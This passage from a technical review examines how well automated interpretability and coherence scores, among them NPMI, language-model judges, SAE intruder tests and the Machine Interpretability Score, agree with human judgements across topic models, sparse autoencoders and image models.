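Here p(x) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The counts come from a large reference corpus, such as Wikipedia. Suppose that, out of 100,000 stretches, 1,000 contain "farm", 500 contain "rice" and 50 contain both. By chance, the two words would appear together in 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 of the stretches, but the actual share is ten times as high, at 0.0005. NPMI is then ln 10 ÷ (−ln 0.0005) = 2.30 ÷ 7.60, or 0.30. It is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that always occur together, and −1 for words that never do. A topic's score is the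 average NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

The division corrects a bias towards rare words. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) show this in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* with two topics that human raters gave full marks. One was "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and the other was "album, band, music, release, song", whose words are much more common. Without the division, they scored 0.61 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, while NPMI gave them 0.59 and 0.56.

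Lau and colleagues reused the topics from the word intrusion study and had about eight online workers rate each one from 1 to 3. They then compared NPMI with the ratings. When they averaged the scores over each model's topics and compared the nine models for each corpus, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.98. For single topics, they were between 0.64 and 0.74. One rater's scores correlated with the average of the others at about 0.63, so NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as a typical rater did.

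The correlations for whole models are uncertain because they are based on only nine data points. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. The nine models are also not fully independent, because they come from three methods at three sizes each.

Lau and colleagues also found that the two human tasks, rating a topic and finding the intruder, agreed only moderately on single topics, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64 for the two corpora. People gave a high rating to a business topic with one stray word, "loch", but in the intrusion task that word distracted them from the true intruder, and only a quarter found it. The topic "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist" made little sense, but everyone found its intruder. An automated score cannot match both tasks perfectly, so researchers have to specify which one they want it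 to predict.

### When the models changed

Once NPMI had this support, developers largely stopped running human tests. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on topic models built with neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none reported a systematic human evaluation.

Hoyle and colleagues then trained one older model and two neural ones on two corpora, with 50 topics each, and had at least 15 people judge each topic in each task. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI scores. The human results were much closer, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and the older model doing better on ratings. For single topics, the correlation between NPMI and the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the corpora.

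They also estimated how often a developer who relied on NPMI would be misled. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as two models, and tested whether the sets differed significantly in NPMI and in human scores. Depending on the set-up, 31 to 48 per cent of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores. For a related measure, C_v, the lowest figure was 19 per cent.

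Jargon was part of the problem. People said they were familiar with D-VAE's words about 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for the other models. One of D-VAE's highest-scoring topics was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". Rare technical terms can get a very high NPMI because they hardly ever occur apart. If "basidia" and "hyphae" each appeared in 20 of the 100,000 stretches in the example above, and together in 18, their NPMI would be 0.98.

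NPMI's high score for such a topic may be correct, since a mycologist would find the topic coherent. When Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, so the original scores had partly measured people's vocabulary. But NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, addressed the vocabulary problem by choosing raters who knew the field. Their topics came from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, and five philosophy students did 330 word intrusion tasks. The intruder was about as common in the corpus as the topic's own words, so raters could not identify it by frequency. Even with these raters, C_v and word intrusion did not always agree. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), a study of topics that change over time, compares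 a traditional coherence score with the judgements of three annotators. The correlation varies widely across models and corpora, and in one case it is 0.007. With only 20 topics for each combination of model and corpus, that figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.45.

The older, higher correlations could be correct for the models that Lau and colleagues studied. Neural topic models often use word representations that encode much the same co-occurrence information as NPMI, so they can score well without being any clearer to a reader. Hoyle and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the highest NPMI for their human tests, which may have narrowed the range of scores and lowered the correlations. Either way, developers cannot rely on a correlation from old models when they use NPMI to compare new ones. Similarly, a score tested on one SAE design may not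 be reliable for ranking others.

### Language models as judges of topics

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT both human tasks, using the same 300 topics and human answers as Hoyle and colleagues. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human scores for both corpora combined. The last column shows how well separate groups of people agreed.

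| Human task | NPMI | ChatGPT | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a topic | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Finding the intruder | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings were clearly closer to the human ratings than NPMI scores were, and almost as close as other people's ratings. This was true even though Stammbach and colleagues used the NPMI settings that had worked best on these topics. ChatGPT had no advantage on word intrusion. It found 72.2 per cent of the intruders and people found 71.2 per cent, but they succeeded on different topics.

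A language model's rating and its success at finding intruders are also different measurements. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares the two on three corpora, with 90 topic models per corpus, and finds correlations of 0.51 to 0.68. When Lau and colleagues compared human ratings with human intrusion scores for whole models, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92. The two studies used different models and corpora, but the gap is too large to assume that the tasks are as interchangeable for a language model as they were for people.

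Ratings can also miss what makes a topic hard to use. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave 2.8 to 3 points out of 3 to a topic about parsing, although users' agreement scores for it were relatively poor.

A topic is also supposed to group documents, and a coherent list of words does not guarantee that it groups them well. Stammbach and colleagues trained models with between 20 and 400 topics and compared each model's grouping of the documents with categories that people had assigned. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists did not track how closely the two matched, but a measure based on the documents did. For this measure, ChatGPT labelled the top documents of each topic, and a topic scored well if most of them got the same label.

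Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, found the same gap with people. Annotators read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, wrote a label for it, and judged how well seven new documents fitted the label. A topic counted as good if these judgements matched the topic model's own ordering of the documents. The procedure resembles explanation and detection for an SAE feature, with people doing both tasks. NPMI was unrelated to this measure of quality, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.01 (Kendall's τ, which tends to give values closer to zero than Spearman's ρ).

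Language models given the annotators' task ranked the topics about as well as a single person did. On Wikipedia articles, the best of six models reached correlations of 0.48 for fit and 0.51 for ranking the documents, while one person's results correlated with the others' at 0.41 and 0.34. On summaries of US bills, the human figures were only 0.09 and 0.18, so matching a person there meant little. No model was best throughout, and each corpus had only 24 topics.

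### The intruder test for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to SAE features. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. In each trial, the judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge must identify the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

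Paulo and Belrose marked the activating tokens in the four genuine passages. The intruder has none, so they marked random tokens in it, roughly as many as in the other passages. They also divided each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups, called deciles, and took all four genuine passages in a trial from the same decile. Over many trials, the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. For the invented place-name feature, a trial might contain passages about Nairobi, Ohio, Lisbon and Peru, and one about tax law.

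Paulo and Belrose did the human test themselves, so the results come from two people who knew SAEs well and had designed the task. On 56 features, they found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the passages came from the highest deciles. They scored over 80 per cent on a third of the features and under 30 per cent on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task on the same features, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation takes three steps. The first converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly the same size for every value:

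z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.256

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which for 56 features is 1 ÷ √53, or 0.137. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.987 and 1.525, which convert back to correlations of 0.76 and 0.91. The formula is approximate for both kinds of correlation, and the true interval for Spearman's is slightly wider. With 200 features, the interval would shrink to about 0.81 to 0.88. The interval reflects only the chance variation in which features were sampled. It doesn't measure how well Claude would match people on a larger language model or another SAE design.

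Even the lower limit, 0.76, is a strong correlation, and noise in the human scores may have reduced it. People did only 10 to 20 trials for most features. If a person's long-run success rate on a feature is 65 per cent, the rate measured over 15 trials has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

Agreement between the two people was similar, at 0.87 on 40 features. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are much rougher because each person did only three to five trials per feature, so one different answer could move a score by 20 points or more.

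Claude also did slightly worse than the people on most features. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, since a judge that found patterns too obscure for people would have outperformed them. But the choice of judge matters. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 per cent of the intruders, barely more than chance, and its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.64.

### Cheaper scores on the same features

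Paulo and Belrose also tested example embedding scoring, which needs no large language model. Like embedding scoring, it uses a small embedding model, but it compares passages with one another instead of with an explanation. The method computes a new passage's average similarity to passages that activate the feature and to passages that don't. If the feature responds to one recognisable thing, a new activating passage should be closer to the first group, and a new non-activating passage to the second.

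The method worked better on strong activations than on weak ones. When Paulo and Belrose used it to tell apart passages from different deciles of the same feature, it did little better than guessing unless one of the deciles was the highest. They suspect that the embedding model reflects the general subject of a passage and makes little use of the marks. If so, two passages about travel would have similar embeddings even if the feature fired on "Nairobi" in one and on nothing in the other. The following Pearson correlations are with the human intruder scores for the 56 features.

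| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test with Claude | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The same formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.66 for the embedding score, well below Claude's. The embedding score is fast enough for a first pass over a large SAE, but too weak for judging whether a particular feature is clear.

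Claude's lead over fuzzing and detection is harder to interpret, because Claude did the same task as the people in this study, while fuzzing and detection test something else and depend on a written explanation. The 0.84 shows that Claude can replace people in the intruder test, but not that the intruder test measures understanding better than fuzzing does.

### What makes the intruder easy to find

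A judge can pass the intruder test without knowing what the feature responds to, because the intruder's random marks may give it away. If the marked words are "Nairobi", "Ohio", "Lisbon", "Peru" and "of", the judge only has to notice that four are names. The trial would be just as easy if the feature fired on all proper nouns. An intruder with a person's name marked would be a much better test of whether the feature is about places.

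Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found a shortcut of this kind. Boltz-1 predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw pieces of protein with the activating amino acids marked, and found the intruder in 34.3 per cent of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were marked found it in 36.3 per cent. The judge was right at least half the time on 17 features, and the rule also met that threshold on 16 of them.

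A preference for one amino acid is a real property of a feature, but biologists hope to find features that represent what a part of the protein does. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders that have the same amino acid marked as the other examples, so that the judge has to use the context. They had no human raters, and it would be useful to know whether biologists also rely on the marked amino acid alone.

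The test's settings can also make a clear feature look obscure. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, its accuracy on 20 test cases with known amino acids was 17 per cent, slightly below chance. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was 97 per cent.

Another weakness comes from the deciles. Suppose a feature fires strongly on cities and weakly on football clubs. Each trial shows either four passages about cities or four about clubs, and a passage about tax law is easy to pick out in both cases. The feature would get a high score even though it responds to two different things.

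Paulo and Belrose tested whether features respond to the same thing when they fire strongly and weakly. They showed a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, five passages that activated the same feature and asked it to find the odd one out, which came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature only signals that one thing is present, strong and weak passages should look alike and the judge should be right about 20 per cent of the time. It was right 51 per cent of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and the odd one from the lowest, so many features respond to something different, or to a fainter version of the same thing, when they fire weakly. Accuracy fell to about 13 per cent when four passages came from the lowest decile and the odd one from the highest, perhaps because the strongest passage looked like the most typical example and the judge avoided it.

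### Understanding a feature without describing it

Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. They count it as interpretable if a person who has seen some examples can tell which new passages will activate it. Similarly, people can often recognise a friend's handwriting or a composer's style without being able to describe it. On this view, explanation scores underrate features that are easy to recognise from examples but hard to describe.

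Their results fit the argument but do not establish it. The correlation of 0.50 between human intruder scores and detection scores allows for features that people understand but the explanations fail to capture. It would also be expected if the explainer wrote some bad explanations of features that are easy to describe. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could have people write explanations for features with high intruder scores and low detection scores. If those explanations also failed, the features would be good candidates for having meanings that are hard to describe.

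Researchers often still need descriptions of features. Someone looking for features about deception in an SAE has to search the descriptions, and a high intruder score cannot confirm that a description is right. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model describe the 17 features that passed their intruder test, then checked the descriptions against a database of known protein functions. The descriptions always named the right amino acid, but the database supported the biological context for only 11 of the 16 features where they could test it. Another feature failed the intruder test, with 42 per cent accuracy, but the database supported its description as a feature that fires on amino acids that bind zinc.

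The intruder test also doesn't measure what a feature does after it fires, such as how the place-name feature affects what the model writes. Jedryszek and Crook note that their zinc features match the biology but may or may not affect how Boltz-1 predicts a protein's shape.

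## Image experiments with human observers

The largest human studies of single units have used image models. Pictures simplify the work because nobody has to describe a unit's behaviour in words. People look at images that activate the unit and guess whether it will respond to new ones, and researchers check the guesses against the unit's activations.

### The two-alternative task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised the standard version of this test to find out how useful feature visualisations are. These are synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had often treated them as pictures of what the unit detects.

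In the usual form of the task, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, called queries, appear between the two sets, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. If a unit responded to stripes, for example, the strongly activating images might include a zebra, a deckchair and a barcode, and the queries might be a tiger and a bowl of soup. Random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

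Participants who saw synthetic examples chose correctly 82 per cent of the time. They reached 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Without examples, they did little better than guess. Experts on neural networks had no clear advantage over other people. Participants' opinions of the synthetic images varied greatly, even though the images helped them choose, so a study that only collected opinions would have produced less clear results.

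Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the queries from the two extremes, so that people would do as well as possible. The 92 per cent is therefore close to an upper limit. People could tell a unit's strongest images from its weakest, but most images fall in between, and the task did not include those.

### The ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability data

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same task on nine image models. They published the answers as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) data, which contain more than 130,000 answers on 767 units, with 30 people per unit. Online workers had to pass practice trials before doing 40 real trials with five very easy ones mixed in. The researchers excluded anyone who failed these checks or answered unreasonably fast. A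 unit's human score is the share of correct answers.

The study mainly tested whether larger models, or models trained on more data, have units that are easier to understand, and found that they do not. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent on every model, and no model clearly beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Scores dropped sharply when the queries came from less extreme parts of a unit's range.

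These data are better suited than most to testing automated scores, because the researchers chose the units at random instead of picking attractive ones, and each answer can be checked against the network's activations. The main weakness is the small number of answers per unit. If people's true success rate on a unit is 80 per cent, the rate measured from 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7 percentage points, so the measured score could easily be anywhere from 66 to 94 per cent. More answers would reduce this error, but the data had already cost about $12,000.

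### A similarity measure in the observer's place

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to automate the task. They used LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by the activity they cause in a trained image network. For each trial, their program picked the query most similar to any one of the nine strong examples. They tested how well its choices matched the human choices in the IMI data for ResNet-50, one of the nine models.

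The match was moderate at best, with the area under the curve (AUC) reaching 0.71 in the early layers. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects and their parts rather than to colours and textures.

For the rest of the paper, Klindt and colleagues used the Interpretability Index, the average similarity among the five images that most strongly activate a unit. They preferred it because the program's accuracy on the task was often too close to its maximum to distinguish good units from very good ones. They also switched to a network trained on a different set of images. The human data therefore support LPIPS as a rough substitute for people on the original task, but support the index only indirectly.

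Klindt then worked with two of the researchers behind the IMI data on a better version, the Machine Interpretability Score (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). It replaces LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure trained on human judgements of which images look alike.

The calculation follows the human task. For each query q, the program averages its similarity to the strong examples, E⁺, and to the weak examples, E⁻, and takes the difference:

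Δ(q) = average similarity to E⁺ − average similarity to E⁻

If the unit is easy to understand, this difference should be larger for the strongly activating query, q⁺, than for the weakly activating one, q⁻. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) ÷ α)

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different queries.

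Suppose the tiger has an average similarity of 0.45 to the striped examples and 0.25 to the others, a difference of 0.20. The bowl of soup has averages of 0.28 and 0.33, a difference of −0.05. The gap between the two differences is 0.25. With α at 0.16, p is σ(0.25/0.16) = σ(1.56), or 0.83. If the two queries had the same difference, p would be 0.5, the same as for a person who was guessing.

The paper's formula multiplies the gap by α instead of dividing by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by the reported α of 0.16 would keep every probability below 0.66, but the published scores go up to 0.99. The reported value therefore makes sense only as a divisor, so the example divides by it.

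The constant α is the only free parameter. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it on a random 5 per cent of the labelled units (about 38) so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. Fitting α can do little to produce a false match, because in a single trial changing it moves the probability closer to or further from 0.5 but never across it.

### Agreement with the existing labels

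Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the automated scores for each model and found a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the human averages. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80, and they estimated the noise ceiling at 0.82. If that estimate is right, the score would correlate at about 0.98 with noise-free human labels.

The ceiling is approximate because it comes from a simulation that draws 30 new answers per unit and treats the noisy observed success rate as the true one. Still, the score is so close to the ceiling that the IMI data can hardly show whether another score is better. Zimmermann and colleagues say that detecting further improvements may require more human labels.

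The result for single units is more informative than the higher correlation for whole models, because averaging over many units hides a lot of error and the model comparison had only 14 points. These came from nine models, two of which appeared in several versions. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated both analyses with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. Both did about as well as DreamSim at comparing models, but for single units their correlations with the human scores were only 0.50 and 0.70. A researcher who had tested LPIPS only on whole models would have thought it nearly perfect and badly overestimated its accuracy on single units.

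### A forecast tested on new participants

The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Zimmermann and colleagues computed the scores before collecting the human answers. They scored all the units that people had not yet judged in two of the nine models, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. From each model they picked the 42 units with the highest scores ("easy") and the 42 with the lowest ("hard"). The easy units averaged 0.99 in both models, while the hard ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. A group of 236 new participants then did the two-alternative task on these 168 units.

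People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier data in between. The score predicted this order, and the predicted success rates were also close to the human ones. Across the new units, the Pearson correlation was 0.85.

The researchers fixed the formula for this forecast before the new answers existed, so they could not have adjusted it to match them. A fit to existing labels doesn't rule out such adjustment, because researchers can try several similarity measures and ways of averaging and keep the combination that fits best. These choices can improve the fit of even a score with one formal parameter. CE-Bench, the SAE benchmark whose sparsity penalty was tuned on the same SAEs that tested it, shows how large the gain can be.

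Choosing the extremes also made the test harder, because selecting the highest scores from thousands of units tends to select units that the score overrates. If DreamSim picked up visual patterns that people do not notice, many of the top 42 units could have baffled the participants. A random sample might contain too few such units to affect the correlation.

Selecting only very high and very low scores raises a correlation, and selecting only the best units lowers it, so the correlation of 0.85 does not show an improvement on 0.80. The differences between the groups are better evidence, but they do not show that the score can separate units in the middle of the range, such as one at 0.85 from one at 0.90.

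That matters for how Zimmermann and colleagues use the score. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 and tended to be lower for more accurate classifiers. People have judged units in only a handful of these models, so the finding about accuracy assumes that small differences in the score mean the same thing in the hundreds of others.

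The forecast also used the same easy task as the original data, with queries from the two extremes, so both the score and the people could succeed for shallow reasons. Even an untrained network with random connections scores above 0.5, because many of its units respond to colour, and a blue query is easy to match with blue examples. Researchers can predict how such a unit responds, but they learn little from it about how a trained model recognises objects. Zimmermann and colleagues call their second experiment causal because they used the score to choose the units. They did not change the networks, so the experiment does not show how the units affect a model's output.

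### A machine measure that did not match people

Biessmann and Refiano (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about automated measures. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, a machine-computed measure of explanation quality gave no consistent ranking of three methods, while people ranked them clearly. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), by the same authors, describes the experiment at greater length.

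The explanations were saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most when a classifier labelled a face as angry or happy. Biessmann and Refiano ranked the pixels with three methods: the plain gradient, layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. They then hid all but the highest-ranked pixels, increasing the visible share from 5 to 60 per cent.

Sixty-two online workers looked at the masked faces and answered "angry", "happy" or "I don't know". A method counted as better if people could name the emotion from fewer pixels. Guided backpropagation came first and the plain gradient last, and the gap was clearest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. The automated measure ran the classifier on the same masked faces and counted a method as better if the classifier still gave the right answer. On this measure, no method was consistently best, and the plain gradient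 sometimes came first.

The classifier's weakness could explain much of this. It was right on 59 per cent of the 114 angry and happy faces in the full dataset, while a program that always answered "happy" would have been right on 61 per cent. If a classifier can hardly classify whole faces, its answers on fragments will be mostly noise. The experiment also used only ten faces. Each masked image got 62 answers from people but only one from the classifier, which alone would make the human ranking look more stable.

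The two measures might still disagree with a good classifier and more faces, because they measure different things. People had to read an emotion from part of a face, which they can do without knowing anything about the classifier. A mask that keeps the outlines of the eyes and mouth will help them even if the classifier relied on the background. The machine measure tests whether the visible pixels are enough for the classifier. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the human test is closer to measuring plausibility, and the machine test is an attempt to measure faithfulness.

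In the two-alternative task, by contrast, people and machine both have to predict the same unit's activation. The Machine Interpretability Score also uses a different kind of model. It replaces the human participant with DreamSim, which imitates human judgements of similarity, whereas the face experiment tests the network under study itself, which had not been trained to match human perception.

The type of explanation also differs. Example images show what a unit responds to across many pictures, while a saliency map concerns one decision about one picture. DreamSim was trained to compare whole images and might do poorly with scattered pixels.

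The existing studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they don't show which difference matters most. Researchers could separate some of them by giving the masked faces to a second, accurate emotion classifier that wasn't used to make the saliency maps. If its ranking of the three methods matched the human ranking, the choice of stand-in would be a likely cause of the disagreement. If it didn't, the maps would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs this test, the success of the Machine Interpretability Score supports automated measures that do the same task as people, but gives little support to machine measures of explanation quality in general.

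### Newer scores with less human evidence

Some human evidence supports several later scores for image models, but none of these scores has passed a test like the forecast. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. In the human study, 71 online workers compared 1,000 pairs of units. They saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit and chose the set whose images looked more alike.

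The workers' majority choice agreed with the score for 79 per cent of pairs. Agreement was over 90 per cent when the two scores were far apart, but only 56 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1. The workers judged how the images looked and never predicted an activation, so the result is evidence about visual coherence, not about whether people could predict what the unit does.

The weak agreement on close pairs may help to explain a result from Chiaburu and colleagues. They computed both the MonoSemanticity score and their own simulation score for 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset. Each score was supported by a human study, but the two did not correlate. The average MonoSemanticity scores all lay between 0.0004 and 0.106, about the range in which the workers' choices had barely matched the score. This narrow range is at most a partial explanation, because averages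 over many units can be more reliable than single comparisons. The scores also measure different things, since only one of them needs a written explanation.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) combines four measurements of a neuron into one number, InterpScore: how selectively the neuron responds to a concept, how much changing the neuron alters the model's output, how stable its response is when the image is distorted, and how often people recognise the concept in images that activate it. The study covers ten neurons in the image model CLIP. Its 110 participants typed two nouns for the main content of each image.

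Bocini averaged the other three measurements to test whether a score without the human part could predict human recognition, but ten neurons are too few to show whether it works. The reported Spearman correlation with human recognition is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.38 to 0.79. The component scores listed in the thesis instead give a correlation of 0.09, which rises to 0.35 without the neuron for Arabic script.

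Bocini also reports that the combined measure predicts human recognition better than selectivity alone. Selectivity alone was easy to improve on, because all ten neurons were chosen for high selectivity and had almost identical selectivity scores. The human task is also limited, because someone who types "sailboat" has recognised a sailboat in the picture but has not shown that they understand when the neuron fires.

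*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) uses similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS to find the odd one out among images, which measures how consistent a unit's most strongly activating images are. A second test compares images across units to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. Because neither test needs written descriptions, the paper proposes using the same method for text and biological data. The abstract of the conference poster gives no comparison with human answers. LPIPS and DreamSim differ widely on single units, which suggests that each similarity model would need its own comparison with human answers. Evidence from photographs would not establish how well a similarity model works on proteins.

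Human odd-one-out data for image models could help test automated interpretability scores. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants saw three sets of images that activate neurons and picked the set that did not belong. They also rated their confidence and how similar the images were, so researchers can compare several human measures with a computed similarity.

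General-purpose AI models have also begun to serve as observers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares methods for generating images that represent SAE features. Four people and two AI models rated the images for 100 features on a four-point scale, without knowing which method had made them, and both groups gave the highest average rating to the same method. This supports using the AI raters to choose between methods that differ clearly, but it does not show that they agree with people about individual features, or that the highest-rated images would help anyone predict an activation. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images helped less than plain photographs.

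*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a task closer to prediction. GPT-5.4 looks at the 20 images that most strongly activate a neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron responds, and then predicts which of ten new images will activate it. The model may find patterns that people would miss, and vice versa. The human evidence for DreamSim can't show whether this happens, because GPT-5.4 is a different observer and makes ten separate decisions instead of choosing between two extremes. Testing it would require people to make the same predictions for the same neurons and images.

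## Concept labels and known units as the answer key

In the two-alternative task, people have to judge each new unit, which is expensive. If people label the contents of a set of inputs instead, researchers can reuse the labels for any unit in any network. To test a scoring method, they can also take units whose correct description they already know and check whether that description scores higher than others.

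### Labelled pixels and written descriptions

An early answer key of this kind came from *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues. They merged five image collections into one called Broden. People had outlined its objects, parts and materials, and had labelled whole images with textures and scenes. A program had added the names of colours. A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports 1,197 labels with at least ten examples each. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

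The method treats each unit as a detector that outlines one concept. It marks where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and compares this area with the area that people outlined for each concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. In the version that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes, a unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

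That threshold is low. A unit and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only 77 of them. It is low partly because of the 0.5 per cent cut. If sky makes up 10 per cent of all pixels, a unit that fires only on sky still cannot get an IoU above 0.05, because its marked area is only 0.5 per cent of all pixels.

A fixed list of labels also limits what a description can contain. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a new kind of human data and MILAN, a method that writes a free description of each unit. The data contain over 50,000 human descriptions, according to *DeViL* (2023), which used them for training. For each unit, annotators saw the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with only the region where it fired left unmasked. Researchers then scored an automatic description by how closely its wording matched the human one. On one such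 measure, the average score was 0.362 for MILAN and 0.382 for *DeViL*.

It is hard to say what a gap of 0.02 means for anyone who wants to understand the units. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object that the comparison tests whether a description fits the top images, which may not represent the unit's behaviour as a whole. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that each unit has a single correct description. Many units respond to several unrelated things, or to a graphical pattern that people have no words for. Two good descriptions of such a unit could share hardly any words.

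### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues used labels on inputs to test the scores. They show that 19 existing ways of evaluating explanations, from crowdsourced ratings to simulation, all compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector contains the unit's activation on every input in a dataset. The concept vector records whether the concept in the explanation is present in each of those inputs, according to human labels, a language model or some other source. Each method then uses a metric to turn the two lists into one score.

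Their example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The activation vector is therefore 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The concept vector for "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the one for "animal" is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as predicting the concept.)

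| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo as errors, and "dog" has perfect precision because precision doesn't count the missing cat. Only IoU scores "pet" above every other label, because it counts both kinds of error.

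Recall matters most in practice, because researchers measure it when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the explanation fits. The method is popular because nobody has to label the images that leave the unit inactive. But recall tends to favour explanations that are too broad, and Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric without this kind of bias. They describe even the two-alternative image task as roughly a measurement of AUC, which has the same tendency.

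### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find such biases in any metric. Both start with a unit and its correct concept vector. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones to random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad, like "animal".

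A sound metric should give the damaged vector a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues put all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell by that much on more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, for real units and also for simulated ideal units, whose activations match the concept perfectly. The real units came from eight set-ups that covered image and language models.

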